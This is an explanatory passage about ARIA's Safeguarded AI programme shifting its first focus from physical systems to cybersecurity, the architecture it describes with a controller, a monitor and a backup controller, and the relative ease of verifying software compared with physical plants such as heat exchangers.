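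Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still intends to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. The plan lists industrial process control and water treatment among the possible applications, and describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour engineers would certify. But the current funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page covers only security software. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for a demonstration on a working plant.

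ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software allows, so the change isn't evidence that physical world models fail. It does show that software is easier to verify than a physical facility. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. Apart from hardware faults, code describes almost completely what a program will do, whereas no document describes a heat exchanger that well. AI that writes proofs faster will help with both, but someone will still have to measure the heat exchanger's UA.

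HASH, a company in the Safeguarded AI programme, is still investing in AI that builds world models, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, although the programme moved away from that area in its revised plan. HASH already works with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies and is looking for manufacturing partners to try the technology.
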